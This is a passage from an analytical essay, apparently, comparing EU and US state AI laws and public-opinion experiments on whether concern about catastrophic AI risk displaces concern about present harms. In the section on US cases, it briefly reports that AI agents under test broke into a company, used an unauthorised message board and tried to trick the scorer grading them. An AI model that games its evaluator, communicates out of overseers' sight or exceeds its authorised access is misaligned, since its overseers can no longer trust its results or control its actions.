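The drafters' main reason was legal. The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and on their reading a risk qualifies only if it comes from those capabilities. Helping someone design a pathogen would therefore qualify if only the most advanced models can do it, but discrimination does not, because less advanced models discriminate too.

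The chairs also thought that other rules dealt better with the risks they had moved. They named the Act's own provisions on high-risk systems, the EU's data protection regulation, and two laws on large online companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Their third reason was that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already had, according to *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from campaigners and academics, including 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

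### What the negotiators and campaigners answered

On 25 March 2025 the people who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and for the Spanish presidency of the Council wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The signatories came from several parties and included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for Spain. They argued that the code's drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks providers must assess. Capability helps decide which models are covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every kind of risk that the definition names. These include risks to fundamental rights, which a model can endanger simply because so many people use it.

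The lawmakers' letter is evidence of what they meant, but a letter written after a law has passed doesn't change its wording, and the definition they agreed on says that a systemic risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, supports them better because it names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose AI models. Recitals guide how judges read a law but don't override its articles, so each side has some support in the text.

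CDT disputed the drafters' facts as well as their reading of the law. It cited research finding that larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English, even as they got better at understanding it. If that holds generally, at least one form of discrimination grows with capability. But smaller models showed the prejudice too, so it is not specific to the most capable models.

CDT's reply to the point about other laws is stronger. Under the AI Act, a vendor that builds hiring software on another company's frontier model must manage only the risks that it can reduce through the design of its own system or by supplying technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the vendor can do little about it, and under the draft the model's developer didn't have to tell the vendor how it had looked for bias. The risk-assessment duties in the Digital Services Act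 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and contains no duty to assess risks to rights. CDT concluded that the drafters had put the whole burden on companies further down the chain, much as Gebru, Hanna and their co-authors had feared in 2023.

The drafters' position on this point has weakened since March 2025, when they could expect the Act's high-risk rules to start in August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed those rules, so one of the laws the drafters relied on doesn't yet protect job applicants.

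The open letter criticised the idea of building on existing company frameworks. Its signatories wrote that all but one of the frameworks cited by the drafters made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. They feared the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". They also quoted the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review edited by Bengio, one of the drafters. It lists biased outputs, privacy violations and abusive sexual images among harms that are "already well established".

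### The July text

The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks and does more for rights than the March draft did. Each signatory must now list risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination and privacy, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent. It must consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel, which gives officials a way to press a company about a risk it would rather ignore. The signatory then analyses the listed risks and decides which are systemic.

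The link to high-impact capabilities still applies at that last step. A provider whose model ranks women's CVs lower than men's must list discrimination as a candidate risk, but it can then drop discrimination because weaker models do the same, and skip the scenarios, the estimates and the rest of the assessment. If it decides that its model's reach makes the risk systemic, it must assess discrimination in full. Even then, the duty is looser than for the four compulsory risks. The provider must set measurable capability tiers for cyber offence, for example, but may judge discrimination by other criteria if it finds tiers unsuitable.

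The third draft did not require the company to consider discrimination. The company must now do so, but it may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, which the second draft did not allow.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world. They also favored the narrow reading, and asked the Commission to announce that it would interpret the duties as covering "only" risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

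Benifei told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that companies had won enough concessions to have no excuse for ignoring the Code. He joined other members of Parliament in protesting that late changes had weakened risk assessment and public transparency, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The members complained that most companies had reportedly seen the full text beforehand, while Parliament had not been consulted. The technology trade association CCIA Europe found the Code too prescriptive and broader in scope than the Act. WITNESS, a human rights group that had protested against the March draft, welcomed a "more balanced" version in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) but said that drafters had still put companies' interests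 ahead of requests to protect rights.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing by 30 July 2025 and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page by one of the participants. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way.

The sample safety framework that METR (2025) published that August gives a hint of how companies may read the chapter. METR based it mainly on the Code and wrote it for an imaginary developer "aiming to address potential catastrophic risks". But METR specialises in such risks, so it would probably have chosen that focus anyway.

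### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can't yet enforce them for models released before August 2025, because companies have until August 2027 to bring those models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

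When enforcement began, the Commission publicly took a broader view than the chairs. It said that providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale harms, and named the Code's four compulsory risks plus "threats to fundamental rights", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office's first formal requests for information were narrower. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems to be when Virkkunen confirmed them publicly. Mondaq describes two sets. One concerned model safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they included developers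 of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and concerned those summaries and copyright.

Other reports blur the two sets of requests. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) said that on 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. None of these accounts mentions a question about discrimination or privacy. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) linked the safety requests to that summer's break-ins, which would explain why the Commission asked about safety even if it had no settled preference for catastrophic risks. Regulators tend to start with whatever has just gone wrong. The larger set of requests was about copyright, which isn't on the Code's list of compulsory risks.

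On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

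People harmed by a biased model have a weaker route to the AI Office. The office opened a complaints tool in August, but the tool doesn't accept complaints that the provider of a general-purpose model has broken its duties. Companies that build on a model have their own channel for such complaints, and insiders can use a whistleblower tool. A rejected job applicant would have to complain about the employer or the software vendor.

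In January 2026 the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation of X after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material made with the chatbot Grok appeared on the platform. The investigation supports the drafters' claim that other laws can deal with such present harms. It also supports CDT, since the Commission could act only because X is a very large platform and could not have reached a developer without one.

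### Displacement or legal scope

Discrimination left the compulsory list while weapons and loss of control stayed, but there is little sign that this strengthened protection against catastrophe. The four remaining risks were already compulsory in December 2024, alongside discrimination, and removing it added no tests for them that its inclusion had prevented. The duties for the most capable models fell from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), though some of the drop may come from merging commitments, and CDT thought the rules on outside assessment had become stronger. Overall, the change looks more like an effort to reduce companies' obligations than one to shift work from bias to bioweapons. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also heard a participant at a closed workshop talk of reducing requirements so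 that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation, which is weak evidence for the same reading.

Companies' willingness to sign the code was limited. If the chairs could ask for only so much, each risk on the list left less room for others, and they kept the ones that companies were already working on. Present and catastrophic harms competed in that sense. But a shorter list of catastrophic risks would probably not have made Meta or Google more willing to accept duties on bias.

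The drafters' reading of "specific to" would exclude discrimination and the negotiators' reading would include it, however many staff the AI Office had. Worry about catastrophe may have made the drafters' narrower reading seem natural. The second draft's criteria for choosing risks included speed, irreversibility and small groups causing large effects, which fit an engineered pandemic far better than a hundred rejected job applications. But the drafters kept discrimination on the list when they applied those criteria in December, so the criteria alone can't explain why it was gone by March.

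CDT Europe's point about limited capacity applies inside the companies, once the Code has set where they assign staff. Checking it would require figures on how signatories divided their safety staff before and after signing. The open letter's survey of company frameworks suggests that most neglected human rights before the Code existed, so the Code can't have started the neglect, though keeping discrimination as a fifth compulsory risk might have ended it.

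## American frontier laws and the everyday harms outside their scope

The EU regulates hiring software and frontier models in a single Act. American states have mostly written separate laws, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. Because an American frontier law deliberately covers only catastrophic risk, it is easier to accuse of being aimed at the wrong target. The accusation is also harder to prove, since another statute in the same state may cover the everyday harms.

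### The bill California's governor rejected

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the first state bill on catastrophic AI risk to reach a governor. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost over $100 million. The bill targeted "critical harms", which Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, illustrates with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Such events counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

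Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. It would also have had to give its safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold the company liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Legislators had already dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

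Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to judging a model by the cost and amount of computing behind it. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

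Someone worried about catastrophe could accept Newsom's point about small models and ask for a wider bill. His point about deployment is the case for use-based rules, which the present-harms camp could also make. But he did not claim that SB 1047 would take anything away from people hurt by biased software. He mentioned that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous 30 days, so the session produced laws on those risks but not on catastrophic risk.

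The blogger Zvi responded to Newsom's veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that the safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. If so, the duties would have fallen on the company that trained the model, and people using it for everyday tasks, such as drafting a party invitation, would not have noticed them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and ignores where they are deployed. So his complaint about deployment probably wasn't the main reason for his veto, unless he had changed his mind. But the new law requires much less of companies. It has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

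### One definition in three states

New York followed in December 2025 with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
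| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Materially the same | Same |
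| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The numbers are only part of the definition. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a risk is catastrophic only if the model would contribute materially to the damage by doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
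- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Apart from its audit requirement, the Illinois law is typical of the three. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it responds. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the dangers of models the developer uses only internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it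 normally sends the state's emergency management agency a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills and foreign rules, found four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, checks for dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, since the companies sell the same models everywhere.

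The Illinois audit is the strongest of the duties, and SB 1047 would have required one too. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the company writes its own framework, and the auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements for it. A company that faithfully follows lax standards could therefore get a clean report.

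### How the definition limits every duty

Nearly everything in these laws, including the frameworks, published assessments and audits, concerns catastrophic risk. Illinois forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban doesn't cover statements about bias. The Act protects whistleblowers only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers that a model ranks disabled applicants lower would have to look for protection elsewhere.

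A company could therefore comply fully without ever testing how its model treats a CV. The single-incident rule also excludes harms spread across many separate cases. Software that wrongly rejects a hundred thousand job applicants harms them one at a time, and a lost job offer is neither an injury nor property damage in the ordinary sense. If a chatbot worsened the mental illness of hundreds of users over a year, the harm would also be hard to count as a single incident, although those users might well be seriously injured.

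Some catastrophes also fall outside these laws. The drug-discovery model that slips past the EU's rules would not be covered, because it is far too small. Newsom's objection about small models therefore applies equally to the law he signed. The findings in another frontier bill, before the Illinois General Assembly, acknowledged this gap, stating that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need a further law.

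### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI. Neither law defines catastrophe or is limited to large models. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling such an audit in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

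Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes independence rules that bar auditors from checking their own earlier work and require them to keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks, whom the state will call independent verification organisations.

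Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a company to hire an auditor, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly says that developers, deployers and operators need not undergo an audit to do business in the state. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told CBS that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", but for now companies can still assess themselves unless another law requires an audit.

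Nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order that moved up the main deadlines. The agency must publish its criteria for the voluntary credential by 1 May 2027, and the register is due to open that year. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier laboratories and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

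Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a company's audit to the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. According to Mondaq, courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The March 2025 version went much further and would have given developers civil immunity for harm done by a model or application that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Depending on which harms the immunity covered, a bill presented as a safety measure could have blocked claims by people like Derek Mobley. That trade-off would have come from the wording of one rule, not from anyone's limited attention, and legislators removed the immunity.

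### The two cases under these laws

The three frontier laws do not help Mobley. Workday is a large company, but ranking job applicants does not take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If its software ran on another company's frontier model, that company would have to report to the state on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not on Mobley's rejections. Illinois lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a hundred job rejections would not qualify. The Illinois Act also rules out private lawsuits. SB 813 would matter to him only if Workday had commissioned the right kind of audit, which would then be evidence that might help either side.

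The Hugging Face break-in comes much closer. OpenAI is plainly a large frontier developer. The American laws apply from the start of training and cover internal use, so they reach a model under test more directly than the EU's Act does. Only SB 53 was in force in July 2026, and whether OpenAI had to file a report under it depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The list in the Illinois Act, which closely follows California's, has four entries:

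- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer, to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody died, and nobody has suggested a loss close to $1 billion, so the incident would have to qualify as deception. The agents used an unauthorised message board and tried to trick the scorer that marked their test. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking, so the exemption may not apply. A lawyer for the company could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and the question seems open. Newsom's order also asks experts whether to extend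 incident reports to loss-of-control events, which suggests that officials aren't sure the present wording covers episodes like this one.

Even a valid report would have done little for Hugging Face, which would have to rely on ordinary law for compensation, as Mobley does. From 2027, a company in its position could file its own report in Illinois. Officials there must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review reports from the public.

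### The complaint from Chicago

An October 2026 editorial in the Chicago Crusader, a Black weekly newspaper, attacked the Illinois law, complaining that its audits start only in 2028 and "ask only whether the machines might end the world". The editorial names people already harmed by other kinds of software. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match. Michael Williams, 65, spent nearly a year in jail in Chicago because of evidence from a gunshot detector. The software first labelled the sound a firecracker, but an employee changed the label. The city paid him $500,000 in March. The editorial also cites a 2019 study which found that correcting a hospital algorithm would more than double the number of Black patients it flagged for extra care.

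"End the world" is an exaggeration, since 51 serious injuries would be enough. The paper is right on the substance, because SB 315 doesn't require auditors to look at discrimination. It is less fair to HB 3773, the state's law on AI in employment. The paper says this law bars biased hiring software "but only requires that we be told", though a ban does much more than require notice.

The editorial opens with the researcher Jacob Coxon's warning and a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence. It says that the people behind them are right, but that "Black Chicago cannot wait on the end of the world." It calls for more law on both catastrophic risk and present harms. It argues that Illinois should start the audits now, extend them to "the loan desk and the squad car", and set fines that a billionaire would feel.

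The Crusader editorial makes most of the charge of misdirection but offers no evidence for the causal claim. It names no bill on policing or lending that SB 315 displaced, and HB 3773 became law in August 2024, almost two years before SB 315. One of its examples, young Black people's use of chatbots for mental health advice, may well involve frontier models. But even the strictest audit of OpenAI would not have freed Williams any sooner.

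The law's sponsors have mostly responded to critics who doubt that catastrophe is possible. Mary Edly-Allen, who carried the bill in the state senate, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told the Daily Herald that the harms are not theoretical. The Crusader would agree with both statements, so they do not answer its criticism.

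Didech's better answer is a bill he introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish the same kind of safety plan, with child protection as part of it, and would have let the public report incidents involving either. Illinois enacted a different law, but the bill shows that a legislator concerned about catastrophe also tried to address present harms in the same text.

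### The complaint that the laws are too weak against catastrophe

People who put catastrophic risk first also criticize these laws. A university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers wrote in The Progressive in 2026, before Illinois acted, that SB 53 and the RAISE Act came closest to dealing with the danger but still fell well short. The student pointed out that companies in California must report a catastrophe within 15 days, but that no public body can then do anything about it. The student called for a legal power, set up in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

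The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the rules, but none of the three laws lets an official stop a model. Illinois forbids large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which lists names, addresses and owners. The penalty for ignoring this requirement is $1,000 a day. A company that fails to publish or report, or that breaks its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies in the top category have annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with the 3% the EU can take.

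The Crusader and the student would use extra regulatory power differently, but they have noticed the same weaknesses. Both dislike letting companies write their own safety rules. Fining a developer for breaking its own framework makes this worse, because a developer that promises less has less to be fined for. Boine and Rolnick found a similar incentive in the EU's reliance on self-assessment. The Crusader and the student also want officials who can act. A regulator with the staff and legal power to inspect a frontier laboratory would not automatically be able to inspect a lender, but legislators could address both complaints.

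### Where states have regulated everyday uses

Most state activity on AI does not concern frontier models. Legislators across the 50 states introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 11% of them, according to *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* in The Stanford Review, a student publication. The article complains that states are scrambling to address visible harms such as synthetic media, nearly the opposite of the Crusader's complaint.

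Of the three states with frontier laws, California has passed the most use-based rules. Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based only on an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision and the worker must get a notice afterwards. AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance at work, including emotion recognition. SB 503 requires developers and users of software that advises clinicians to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a foreseeable risk of bias. SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, so at least one American audit rule addresses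 a present harm.

The Robo Bosses bill gives some support to the idea of a trade-off. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that unions sponsored the 2026 version and that business groups opposed it for its broad definitions. Newsom signed it on 30 September, three weeks after signing the laws on auditors. If the frontier law had made him less willing to regulate in 2025, that effect ended within a year. It seems likelier that he disliked the earlier bill.

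Illinois's HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect in January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that discriminates against protected groups in recruitment, hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. Of the state laws mentioned here, it would help an applicant like Mobley most, because he could bring a discrimination complaint against the employers. SB 947 would not help him, because it covers dismissal and he was never hired. New York's best-known rule on hiring software is a New York City law that has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023.

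Some of the broadest rules on automated decisions come from Colorado and Connecticut, which wrote them without a frontier statute like SB 53. Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 requires companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care. Legislators postponed it in 2025 while businesses pressed for a narrower law. Connecticut's SB 5 takes effect in stages from October 2026. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants when they are dealing with an automated tool and give them written notice before using it to make a decision. Colorado's delay shows that a law regulating uses of AI can stall for reasons other than a frontier law.

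On this evidence, states with frontier laws have not passed fewer rules on everyday uses of AI. California has passed more of them than Colorado or Connecticut, and Illinois had one before it passed a law on catastrophic risk, though New York has left hiring software largely to its biggest city. But three states are too few to show that frontier laws lead to more or fewer everyday rules, and California regulates heavily in general. The number of rules is also a poor measure of whom they cover. HB 3773 is an employment law and SB 315 covers only frontier developers, so neither would apply to the gunshot detector that led to Michael Williams being jailed.

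## Whether talk of catastrophe draws public concern away from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, lowers concern about the harms AI is doing now. Bender and Hanna, as well as *Nature*'s editors and others, asserted versions of it in 2023, usually with regulators in mind. A count of state laws can show whether rules on catastrophe and rules on everyday harm appear in the same places, but not whether worry about one reduces worry about the other.

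For talk of catastrophe to change regulation through public opinion, people who read about extinction must start to care less about biased software or fake images. Politicians must then notice this and write a different law, or drop one they would have passed. Ministers and their advisers could also read the same headlines and shift their own priorities without any change in public opinion. Nearly all the experiments study ordinary readers.

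### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran in 2024. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

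Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between the groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked about *capability*, meaning how likely AI is to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question mixes up two things, so the second study asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the outcome will happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). The third study asked all three questions.

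The table gives the change in the average rating among people who read the existential headlines. The p-value, in brackets, is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
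| Existential risks: capability, 1–10 scale | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Immediate risks: capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate risks: capability, 1–10 scale | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate risks: likelihood, 1–10 scale | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate risks: impact, 1–10 scale | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

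The headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates in the rows on immediate risks are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. Only one of the six, from Study 1, remains significant after the correction, so this is weak evidence that worry spreads from one kind of harm to the other, as Häggström thought it might. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

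The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 was clearly significant before the correction, but afterwards its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That does not show there was no effect. Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the fall, because it tested the same question and found a small rise. The rise had an uncorrected p-value of 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, and that is hard to square with a true fall of 0.42.

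But Study 3 was not an exact repeat of Study 2. In Study 2 each person rated only one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, while in Study 3 everyone rated them all. Half the people in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so the fall could still be real but limited to Britain. Oddly, the same headlines in Study 2 also seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, though that rise could easily be due to chance. If readers did come to see a harm as less serious but more likely, it isn't obvious that the headlines distracted them from it.

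### What five headlines can't show

The existential headlines shifted belief in AI's catastrophic capability by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Even if a shift this small does not displace other worries, a larger one might. The experiments also measured people's views immediately after a single exposure, whereas the charge is about years of coverage.

Ratings also let a participant score extinction, biased hiring and job losses all highly, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about attention, which is limited. Studies 1 and 2 did include rankings, a petition and, in Study 2, questions about support for AI policies. These measures come closer to politics, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the three ratings.

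None of the participants was an editor deciding what to print or a minister deciding what to fund. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", a more modest claim than the paper's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about chatbots, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms harder to see. An institution could have that effect even if citizens' worries stayed the same.

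Daniel Friedrich found a stronger result in a much smaller experiment with 82 students. Those he asked about AI safety first reported more support for policies against AI bias (a standardised effect of 0.23). Across the whole sample, students who worried more about one kind of harm tended to worry more about the other (a modest correlation of 0.28). He concluded that the two causes look like allies in public communication.

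The survey was a four-week project for a course on AI governance, posted as a preprint, and it is weak evidence. Friedrich compared three attitudes (how serious the problem is, support for policy, and support for research funding) in both directions, and only this comparison was significant. With six independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four. His null results are weak evidence too, since 82 people are too few to detect a small drop in concern. Still, the survey doesn't contradict the larger experiments.

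### When people have to choose

People asked about AI's dangers one at a time worry about nearly all of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships. In various polls, around 60% were also concerned about losing control of AI. On these figures, people seem about as concerned about catastrophe as about everyday harms.

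Differences between concerns about AI appear when people have to trade one off against another. In October 2025 Trippenbach and his colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

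Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, and even 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

This finding fits poorly with the idea that talk of doom is so gripping that people ignore everything else. It doesn't test distraction directly, though, because a message can fail to persuade and still take up space in the news. Three messages per theme is also very few. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

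The result also gives the present-harms camp less support than it seems to. None of the six themes was biased hiring software or wrongful arrest. The closest was inequality, which people often picked as least persuasive, along with mental health and extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are a catastrophic risk on any definition, including those in the American frontier laws, did moderately well. So people respond more to concrete threats, such as a lost job, a child in danger or a weapon, than to abstract ones, whichever camp raises them.

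Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and their aim is nearly the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis would predict. They want rules against catastrophe, and they advise getting them by talking about jobs and children. For example, public anger over a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability, and the same measures could later catch a more dangerous model. They admit that this may not happen, because legislators could settle for parental controls, and then the anger would be gone. Their focus groups gave another reason for caution, since people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

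Other polls don't make people choose. In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll*, 64% of Americans back regulation like the EU's, and 75% want the government to restrict what companies can do when training models. The EU's law mostly regulates how AI is used, while limits on training restrict its capabilities, so a large part of the public seems to want both. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* explains that surveys like these are hard to compare because people's attitudes have many sides and the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. All the experiments and the five-country survey also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies, so loss of control may feel less abstract now than it did to the people who ranked it last.

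### Searches, followers and grants

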